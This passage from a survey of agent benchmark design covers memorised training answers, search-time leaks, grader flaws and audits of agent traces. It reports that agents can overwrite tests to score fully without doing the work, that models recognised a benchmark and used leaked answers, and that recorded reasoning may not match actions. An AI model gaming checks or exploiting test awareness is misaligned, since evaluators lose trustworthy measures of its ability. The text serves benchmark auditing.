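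The method needs a complete list of possible states and the probability of each observation, so it is poorly suited to discovering new hypotheses. Suppose a similar program played the 2-4-6 game with only two rules on its list, "even numbers rising by two" and "any numbers rising by two". A "yes" to 1-2-3 is impossible under both. When an observation is impossible under every listed state, the Belief-State Engine reports the problem to a human operator and continues with a preset belief. A program that worked this way could not add "any increasing numbers" to its list.

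EpiCompass, a system by Yu and colleagues, keeps a tree of the hypotheses proposed so far. After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis against all the data and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model then divides its confidence among the hypotheses. When it needs a new hypothesis, it proposes four candidates and chooses one based on the evidence and on whether the candidate opens a new direction. Before the agent submits an answer, it has to review the whole tree, and it may run more experiments if any remain in its budget.

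EpiCompass did better than the alternatives on three benchmarks with three models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its largest relative improvement over the strongest alternative on *NewtonBench* was 19.9%. Yu and colleagues also counted fewer cases in which the agent kept a belief despite conflicting evidence. All methods had the same number of experiments, but EpiCompass makes extra calls to the model to compare candidates and update beliefs, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

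This result seems to contradict Ríos-García and colleagues, who concluded that the harness hardly matters, but they compared only two harnesses, and neither kept track of hypotheses. Both were simple loops that differed in how the model requests a tool. In their analysis, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. We can infer little from these figures about a harness that does keep track of hypotheses.

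### Whether a written belief is the real one

Studies of agent traces assume that an agent's written reasoning reflects what it believes. Jhaveri and colleagues checked this in their number game and found that a model's stated guess generally matched the hypothesis it was using.

The tiger experiment gives a reason to doubt that an agent's recorded belief is the one it acts on. According to the published scores, the agent that kept a written note gave each door a probability of 50% on average. An agent that believed this should have listened, but this one opened a door at once. It still chose safely in 32 of 40 games, well above the 20 or so expected from guessing, so it must have used the sound it had heard, although its recorded belief does not reflect this. However, the recording may be at fault, because the researchers entered 50-50 whenever they could not read clear probabilities from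 the note.

A trace can also be incomplete. Zheng and colleagues wanted to count exploratory words in four models' reasoning but could read the reasoning of only two. If a model considers a contrary result in hidden reasoning and dismisses it for a good reason, it may appear from the visible trace to have ignored the result. A model may also write that it has changed its mind and then act as before.

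Benchmark designers can avoid part of this problem by testing what the agent submits instead of what it seems to believe. Once the agent learns that 1-2-3 fits the rule, the guess "even numbers rising by two" contradicts that result. Jhaveri and colleagues already convert each guess into a small program to decide whether a test is confirming. Designers could use the same program to check the guess against every earlier result and measure how often a model repeats a guess that its own tests have refuted.

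## Audits for answers memorised in training

The studies of searching and revising assume that the agent does not know the hidden facts at the start. An agent that already knows them can pass an interactive task with very little interaction, which can happen when the facts are the same in every run and the model saw them in training. Suppose the crash in the sales program was a real fault in public software, and the developers published their repair years ago. A model trained on that repair could go straight to the line that reads numbers and make it accept commas, without ever printing the row, and get the same score as an agent that had investigated.

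In the main audit for memorised answers, researchers give the model the task text without the files or the game and ask for something it should be able to learn only by acting. A high score does not prove that the model memorised the answers, because the text may contain clues and a well-informed model can often guess. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with the model's score on similar tasks whose answers it is less likely to have seen. A model that scores low may still have memorised answers, since it may recall a code fix only when it sees the surrounding code.

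### Naming the faulty file without the code

Researchers have audited SWE-bench more closely than any other agent benchmark. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a written report of a fault, called an issue, and the code from before the developers repaired it. Hidden tests check the agent's repair. The agent is supposed to find the fault by searching the project, which has about 760 Python files on average.

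*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only the issue and the project name, and asked which file contained the fault. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix changed. The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | Average without issues that contain a file path or import line | OpenAI's o3, all issues |
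|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% | 69% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 39% | 59% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 50% | 37% | 55% |

Models named the right file about half the time even for issues outside the benchmark, which means much of the 67% can be explained without memorisation. The evidence for memorisation is the 17-point gap between the two results. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember both the tasks and the projects they come from. The averages support the claim about tasks better than the claim about projects, because the models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects.

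The tasks being compared are not perfectly matched. Engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the file easier to infer, and the newer issues may be harder to locate in the code.

In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the real repair had changed and had models write them again. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original (a token is a word or part of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects. For o3-mini, it was under 4% on SWE-bench Verified, although that model had named the right file in 68% of the tasks, so a model can evidently identify where a fault is without being able to reproduce the code from memory.

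The researchers also showed models the code just before a repair and let them continue it. In 12% to 32% of tasks, depending on the model, the continuation reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. This test had no comparison set, and some of the passages may have been short enough to guess.

### The effect on scores

A model that saw a repair in training may not need it to solve the task. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks that a model had probably seen to estimate how much contamination raises scores. To identify those tasks, they checked whether the model could complete rare snippets from the project, and whether the repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. They did not look for repairs that match the original, because a capable model can arrive at the same repair independently, and a model that remembers the repair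 can write it differently.

For most of the leading systems, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The best system solved 79% of all the tasks and 75% of the remaining ones. More than half of this small drop comes from the larger share of difficult tasks among those remaining. If the system had kept its usual success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76% on the remaining tasks.

Memorised answers seem to have raised the scores of older models more than those of recent ones. Wu and colleagues found that removing contaminated tasks lowered the score by 42.5% of its original value for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for those from 2025. This is good evidence that recent scores do not come mostly from memorised answers. But the remaining tasks come from projects that the models saw in training, so the method cannot detect an advantage from knowing the project.

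Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for that advantage by disguising the projects. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it does. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The new names and order varied with a random seed, and each model attempted three versions of every task.

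| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81% |

Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes, while rewording the issue made little difference. The researchers broke down the extra actions of two models and found that more than 80% went into exploring the project. On one task from Django, a popular web framework, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same repair. The agent had known where to look when the names were familiar, so renaming restored some of the partial observability that the task was supposed to have.

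But the new names also remove useful information. "Query" describes what the code does, while "Ledger" is misleading. To test whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of actions is more informative. It rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

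*RepoMirage* (2026) found that GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. A model might do this because it remembered the repair or because a clear description led it to an easy fault, so agents' records alone would not be enough to show whether it had memorised the answers.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in 2026, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

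The company began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

Faulty tests favour models that have memorised the repair. If a test requires a name that neither the issue nor the code reveals, a careful agent cannot discover it by exploring and fails the task, even though the benchmark is meant to reward careful exploration over recall.

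To search more widely for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the real repair, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the corrected line.

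The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. The hint in the prompt almost states the repair. OpenAI calls the model's answer the exact repair, but the model put the new check too early in the function, where it would block some valid logins.

The company found such cases in every model it tested but gives no count of the tasks affected. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which human experts revealed each issue piece by piece before the model had seen any code. For every model, they saw signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled details of the repair or its tests. The 65% probably includes good guesses, because they counted naming the right file as a sign of leakage, and models can often do that for issues outside the benchmark.

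### Games with published walkthroughs

Text adventures seem even easier to pass from memory, because the map and puzzles of a published game stay the same and players have written detailed guides. In these games, the player reads descriptions of places and types commands, and must explore to find objects and solve puzzles. *Low Impact Fruit* points out that walkthroughs for Zork I, a well-known text adventure, have been all over the internet for decades.

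Models have nevertheless played it badly. In *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had up to 500 moves per game. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged about 75 of 350 points. Its reasoning included the statement that the game's maze "has a specific solution", but it then considered dropping items to mark its path or trying directions systematically. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) also reports that all the leading models tested struggled in this maze.

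Models may remember much less about text adventures than they could have read in training. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini, without access to the environment, for routes between places in 11 of these games. The model scored below 20% on every game and below 10% on eight of them. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT could describe Zork I but could not give a full walkthrough.

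Models may also fail to use what they remember. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tested two models with ten questions about graphical adventure games, without showing them the games. Three of GPT-4o's answers contained signs of prior knowledge or invented details. In one case, it knew a detail specific to the game but failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played. Unlike a remembered software repair, which may be only a few lines long, a walkthrough helps only if the agent can match each instruction to its current position in the game.

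A game without a published solution can provide clearer evidence of problem-solving. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a newer model succeeding at a custom game that earlier agents had failed. The game's creator checked that no hints had leaked between parts of the system, then examined the agent's process and found that it had tried and revised several ideas before solving one of the puzzles. This is only one game, but false starts are useful evidence against memorisation because an agent that remembers the answer has little reason to make them.

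### The colour code in ARC-AGI

Memorised training data can help a model even when nobody has published the test tasks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles give no sequential feedback, but memorisation could affect interactive tasks in the same way.

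Language models receive the grids as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. The link between 3 and green is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC-AGI material. This does not show that it had seen any private test puzzles, because the public puzzles use the same code.

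The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model could gain an advantage without seeing a test puzzle. A developer has a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats this, potentially with millions of puzzles. A private test puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has practised, so the model has much less to work out during the test.

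The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, perhaps unintentionally. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that they cannot measure how much it helps. The colour code shows that the model knew ARC-AGI data, but not that it had trained on generated puzzles. Some developers openly use generated puzzles. The team that won the foundation's 2025 competition relied heavily on them and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set.

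Practice on similar tasks during training makes some parts of an interactive task easier than others. A model that had played a million games of Battleship would know good questions to ask, but it would still have to find the ships in each new game. When the task is to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, practice on very similar games could remove most of the challenge.

### Defences and their limits

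A private test set keeps the tasks out of public training data, which prevents direct memorisation if nobody leaks them. However, anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the tasks to the company that runs it, so Chollet and colleagues call one of their sets "semi-private" and say that it carries some risk of leakage. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks, because they can't audit tasks they can't see. Such faults can be common. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that showed fewer signs of contamination, but withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

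Keeping test tasks private does not prevent developers from training models on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore recommends making private sets substantially different from any public examples, as it has tried to do for ARC-AGI-3, so that training on variations of the public tasks should help less. It is hard to decide what counts as different, since two games may look unalike and still reward the same strategy. A model may also do badly because the format is unfamiliar, even if it adapts well in other settings.

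Drawing the hidden state at random for each run, as in Example A, protects a task against memorised answers even after its text and code become public, if the random part affects what the agent needs to discover. Developers can still train on the program that generates the tasks. Disguising a software project changes the names but leaves the fault and its repair the same, so a model that recognises the problem can still recall the solution.

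Generated environments may also be too easy. In *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the best score on a set of generated cooking games was 100%, while no model averaged more than 13.4% on 54 human-written games, despite probable contamination. The gap is weak evidence about memorisation, because the human-written games are generally longer and only 57% of their points were reachable within the 100-step limit. But it shows that replacing published games with generated ones may also remove much of the difficulty.

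Designers can also alter familiar facts, as *NewtonBench* does with physical laws, so that a remembered answer is wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to the conditions of well-known school problems and found that scores could fall by more than half. But knowing the original then becomes a disadvantage, because a model may take an altered condition for a typing error and solve the usual problem, which would be a sensible response to some real requests. Invented facts avoid this conflict with what the model already knows. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory across several coding sessions, uses hidden random tokens that no model could have learned in training. Giving the correct token shows that the agent retrieved it, but not that the agent can reason about what it retrieves.

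Finally, designers can use tasks created after the model's training data ends. This is simple and keeps the tasks realistic, but it works only until the next model trains on them. Companies do not always publish that date, and when they had not, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before release. New tasks can also be scarce and differ in difficulty from old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17% of the 110 newer tasks and 47% of SWE-bench Verified, but this difference alone cannot show how much it had memorised. A new task may also draw on knowledge the model already has. A recent record of an old role-playing game would still have familiar rules, so *MemGround* (2026) uses records of games with relatively new rules.

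### How much knowledge a fair test may reward

All these defences depend on a judgment about which knowledge an agent should be allowed to use. Remembering that a particular Django repair added `edit_only` answers one task, whereas knowing how Django organises its files, or that a missing value can crash a program, helps with many tasks that the model has never seen. A good agent should use this more general knowledge, as an experienced developer would. In the tiger problem, the agent needs to know from the start how reliable its hearing is to decide when to stop listening.

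The ARC Prize Foundation wants to exclude nearly all learned knowledge from ARC-AGI-3. The tasks allow only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as object persistence, simple geometry and basic physics, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. The foundation argues that a test of learning should not reward a model for having covered the subject in training. Without that advantage, people and models can start from a similar position, and a model can't make up for slow learning by knowing more facts.

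Cui and colleagues instead treat the use of existing knowledge as an ability to measure. They argue that it matters most when an agent has few chances to experiment, or when a mistake would be serious or irreversible. For example, an agent should know that a command deletes files without having to run it. On this view, a test that excluded existing knowledge would miss much of what makes an agent useful.

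The two positions are compatible if the tests serve different purposes. A company choosing an agent to maintain Django has reason to value its knowledge of Django, and disguising the code would make the test less relevant. A researcher who wants to know how the agent would handle an unfamiliar private project should disguise the code or use a different project. Neither has a reason to reward an agent for remembering how the fault in the test was fixed, because the next fault will need a different fix.

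## Audits for answers and shortcuts found during a test

An agent that has memorised nothing can still succeed without investigating the problem if it can find the answer, or a way around the task, during the test. The agent repairing the sales program might find the developers' published repair online. It might also submit a repair that doesn't work and pass anyway, because the tests that check it never open a file with a comma in a price.

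### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues rests on two equivalences:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the grader reports success

Besides task validity, the standard discussed earlier, a test needs outcome validity, meaning that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an incapable agent pass, or when the task is impossible even for a capable one. Outcome validity fails when a lax grader accepts wrong results or a rigid grader rejects correct ones.

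Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and measured the effect of some of the flaws they found.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | serve simulated airline and shop customers | some requests call for no change to the database | an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | carry out paid software jobs | agents can overwrite the tests | an agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
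| KernelBench | write fast programs for graphics chips | the test inputs vary too little | the share of correct programs is 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | use copies of websites | lenient text matching and an unreliable judge | scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair software | tests miss some errors | wrong repairs can pass in about 5% of tasks |
| OSWorld | operate a computer | live websites changed after the release | 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer work, and one agent's score on that part is 28 points too low |

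One SWE-bench error involves a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The test removes x and y from the same rows, so a repair that deletes missing values from each list separately passes. But if x were missing in one row and y in another, this repair would pair the remaining x and y values incorrectly. In WebArena, one task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the language model judge accepted it.

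Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. These totals mix serious and minor flaws. MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with task-validity problems only because its instructions omit the versions of tools such as Python. It counts the same in that total as SWE-Lancer, where an agent can replace the tests. Cybench, a set of security challenges, was the only benchmark to pass every check for task and outcome validity.

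Small grading errors can substantially change a ranking when many systems have similar scores. In BIRD, agents turn questions into database queries, and a review of a sample of the reference queries found that about 12% were wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated how far such errors could change the ranking, assuming every verdict is equally likely to be wrong. They found that the first-place system, which scored 74.9%, could belong anywhere from first to thirteenth.

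They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark on attacking vulnerable web applications. The grader had counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. This raised success rates by 32.5 percentage points. They found a second flaw because agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often, in every trial run. A score of zero can also be a warning. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

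### Agents that do nothing

In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. But the grader checks that the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent can pass without looking up the booking to find this hidden fact.

The agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that replied to every request by printing all the data did slightly better, with 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, because some tasks require only that the reply contain a short text such as "4".

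Because agents vary from run to run, some benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. This stricter measure makes the problem worse. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every task would succeed four times in a row only 32% of the time. The agent that does nothing behaves identically in every attempt, so its score stays at 38%.

Running such an agent costs almost nothing, yet only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, came with results for a trivial agent of any kind. The GAIA paper tested a plain search engine on its questions for general assistants. An agent that acts at random instead detects tasks that can be solved by luck. Comparing a model with it can also show how weak the model is, as in the map experiment by Sandfuchs and colleagues. The ARC Prize Foundation uses random play to screen the games in ARC-AGI-3. Neither baseline would detect that Example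 A needs no adaptation, because an agent must still run three well-chosen tests to solve it. The agent with a fixed plan would detect this.

Designers could raise τ-bench's standard by keeping the impossible requests, requiring the agent to give the correct reason for refusing them, and reporting these results separately from those of tasks where something has to change. This is preferable to deleting the requests, which would make an agent that granted every refund look better than it should. Anthropic recommends including cases where an action is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

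### Published answers on the web

Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers, so an agent with web access may find them during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) calls this search-time contamination. It can affect a model whose training ended before the benchmark existed, so *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) treats it separately from contamination in training.

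Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents and recorded how often they retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA (advanced science questions). In some runs, the agent mentioned the published answer in its reasoning and favored it over its own.

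Contaminated questions might be easier than the others, so a higher score on them would not prove that the leak helped. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This check mattered most for GPQA, where agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the others, but blocking the site still lowered one agent's accuracy on them.

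The effect on the overall score is small, since even a drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions would change the total by only half a point. But the experiment covers one website, and copies can appear elsewhere. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages had helped, though the filter depends on the dates recorded for each page. The rates also vary by search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

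In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for leaks from six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between pages that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. The oldest sets leaked most, because exam-preparation sites and forums have copied them for years. For MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and answered 98% of those correctly. For the newer MedXpertQA, it found about 1% of the answers.

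Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, but that figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so it amounts to about six questions. They compare questions that had leaks with different questions that did not, and assume that both groups are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86% on questions where its search had turned up benchmark-related web addresses and 90% on the rest, possibly because it searches longer when a question is difficult. The rerun with a blocked site is stronger evidence because it uses the same questions.

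The problem also appears in commercial products. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer.

### A model that recognised the test

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on questions written for searching, such as those in BrowseComp, instead of exam questions. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, though it has also turned out to have leaks.

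In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection method found more solutions that bypassed the intended search. The correction cites the company's account of evaluation awareness on BrowseComp, where the model recognised the test while working on it. Anthropic made similar corrections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

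| Model and set-up | Score before | Score after | Treatment of the newly flagged solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 marked wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 run again with the leaks blocked, 8 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 run again with the leaks blocked, 5 still correct |

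The corrections are all below one percentage point, so known leaks explain very little of these scores. The models solved 13 of the 22 repeated questions without the leak, which suggests that marking every flagged solution wrong is somewhat too strict. Rerunning a question slightly favours the model, because it gets another attempt. The counts include every kind of unintended solution, so they do not measure how often the model recognised the test. They are also minimums, since the original detection method missed all of these cases and the new one may miss others.

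It is harder to prevent a model from recognizing a benchmark than from finding its answers by accident. Testers can block the copies they know about, but a model that has recognized the benchmark could look for others.

### A fixed collection in place of the live web

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so all agents search the same material and no new copy of the answers can appear in it. For each question, the collection contains about six documents with the necessary evidence and 76 that are related but unhelpful.

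OpenAI's o3 received each question in the benchmark with its answer and searched for pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. A third of the questions were dropped because o3 found no evidence, a page could not be copied, or the students could not complete the chain of clues. The 830 that remain may therefore be easier than the original set, and they may suit o3, which was also among the models tested.

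In return, researchers can vary the search tool while keeping everything else the same. They can also put all the evidence in the prompt to create a full-information condition like the ones in the experiments with withheld facts.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | All evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
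| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

These 2025 models could answer most questions once they had the evidence, but they lacked the ability to find it. Qwen3-32B made only about one search per question. A better search tool more than doubled GPT-4.1's score, and a test on the live web would not have separated this effect from the model's own ability.

The fixed collection also makes it possible to estimate roughly how much repeated searching helps. When Chen and colleagues entered the whole question as a single query, the first 100 results contained 48% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 79% with the same search tool, searching about 22 times per question and seeing five results each time, or roughly 109 in all. The benefit comes from using several queries, but not necessarily from adapting them to earlier results, because an agent could have written some of them in advance.

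Even when a closed collection keeps answers out of the search results, a model can still remember them, so its scores need a no-retrieval baseline, the score the model gets without any search tool. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions without any tools. BrowseComp-Plus draws on the same questions, so a model that scores 50% on it may have found very little by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* uses questions about recent events and replaces them over time, which lowers the baseline but makes scores from different months harder to compare.

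Critics can object that a closed collection is unlike the web. Chen and colleagues' collection of a hundred thousand documents is far smaller than the web, and they gathered the unhelpful ones by searching for parts of the questions. *CAFE* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, accepts that a live search service reflects realistic browsing but notes that it limits controlled comparison.

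Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding general web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with search by meaning, but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that the smaller collection is large enough to compare systems. The evidence is thin, because the only two models in this test scored about 10% or less, and a strong agent might lose more or less than they did. A later version, described in *CORE* (2026), has agents search for the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions among 553 million documents, from a web collection that other people had built for another purpose. This answers much of the objection about size, but the test can only use questions for which the new collection supports every step.

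Tests on the live web can break when websites change, as the OSWorld tasks did, and an agent can then fail through no fault of its own. The fixed collection is better for comparing how well models search. A company that wants to know how its product will perform next month still has to test it on the live web and record the pages it opens.

### Tasks that one search can solve

Even without a leak, a question can be easier than it looks because one clue gives away the answer. In *InfoMosaic-Bench*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such questions. Their 621 tasks cover medicine, finance, maps, video and the web, and some combine several of these. In one task, the agent must find a clinical trial that tests a skin bacterium and has a study site north of a certain motorway in Chicago, which requires information about both the trial and the map.

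Language models wrote the tasks in two stages. In the first, a model collected facts with specialised tools and combined them into a question with several conditions. The researchers discarded questions that had taken too few tool calls to write. In the second stage, another model tried to answer the question from each condition separately, using only web search. If one condition gave away the answer, the system made that condition vaguer or merged it with another. It repeated this until no single condition was enough and the model could not find the answer by web search. People then reviewed a sample.

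The filter is weaker than it sounds. GPT-5 answered 38.2% of the finished tasks correctly using only web search. "Cannot be solved by web search" therefore means that one model failed to solve the task that way when the researchers built the benchmark. Kim and Liu's definition of an agentic task has the same weakness.

Making a condition vaguer removes a shortcut, but it may also change what the benchmark measures by making the question less natural or leaving it with a second valid answer. A task can also require several sources without having sequential dependence. In Example A, an agent could look up all the trials of the bacterium and all the sites north of the motorway in either order, then compare the lists. To test adaptation, designers would need conditions that the agent can look up only after resolving an earlier one.

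Specialised tools improved results on maps and video but lowered them on medicine, finance and the combined tasks. Du and colleagues attribute 22.4% of failures to choosing the wrong tool or using it incorrectly. An agent may therefore score low because of trouble with the tools, even if it knew what to look for.

### Checks of the path

A correct final answer looks the same whether the agent worked it out or copied it, so auditors also examine the agent's trace. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish the queries, the pages visited and the evidence used. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The working agent has no access to the final test data, a second agent calculates the score with a standard program, and a third checks each run for signs of gaming the evaluation. The researchers compared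 the third agent's verdicts with human judgments before relying on it. Without such a comparison, this kind of check can be unreliable, as it was when the WebArena judge accepted an answer of 53 minutes although the correct answer was 63.

Path checks can also reject a good solution that the designers did not expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because a model may take an unusual but correct route. Anthropic gives an example from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but it failed the task as written. Checks of the result alone have the same problem if they assume a single solution.

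The risk is smaller if the check covers the information an agent obtained, not the order of its actions. In the refund task, only the database contains the ticket's status, so every sound refusal depends on reading it. A designer can require that the agent has seen the status without prescribing which tool it used or when. Partial observability makes this possible, because a fact that the agent cannot know or infer beforehand must appear somewhere in its observations. Requiring the agent to have seen a particular file would be unfair in a software repair task, where an experienced developer might recognise the fault from its description alone.

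Leaked answers need a different rule, since an agent may find one by accident after it has already solved the problem. Auditors can block the page and repeat the task, as Anthropic did with its multi-agent runs, to give such an agent the chance to succeed again. This requires another run for each flagged question, but auditors don't have to guess from the transcript whether the agent needed the leak.

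## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 combines many of the safeguards discussed so far. Its games come without instructions, most of them are private, random play almost never wins them, and the score depends on how many actions an agent needs. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released the benchmark in March 2026. The leading models scored below 1% at the time and close to 100% by the autumn. ARC Prize has published replays, records of human players, and its side of a dispute about what the scores mean.

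### Inside a game

The agent sees a grid of 64×64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The available actions depend on the game and can include up to five keys, undoing the last action and clicking on a cell. After each action the agent receives the new grid, or a short sequence of grids if something moves. Nothing changes while the agent thinks. The prompt tells the agent that it is playing a game and should win, but the agent has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

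Each game has several levels, and the 25 public games have six to ten each. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements. The games' public names are codes, such as ka59, that reveal nothing about the games.

In the tiger problem, the agent knows how the world works but not what state it is in, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 agent can see most of the state but does not know the rules or the goal. The POMDP model still applies if the rules count as part of the hidden state.

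The games are also deterministic, so anyone who has recorded a winning run can win again by repeating the same actions without looking at the grid. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human runs, much like the lookup table that undermines Kim and Liu's formula. An agent therefore needs sequential feedback only if it has not seen the games before.

### How ARC Prize selected the games

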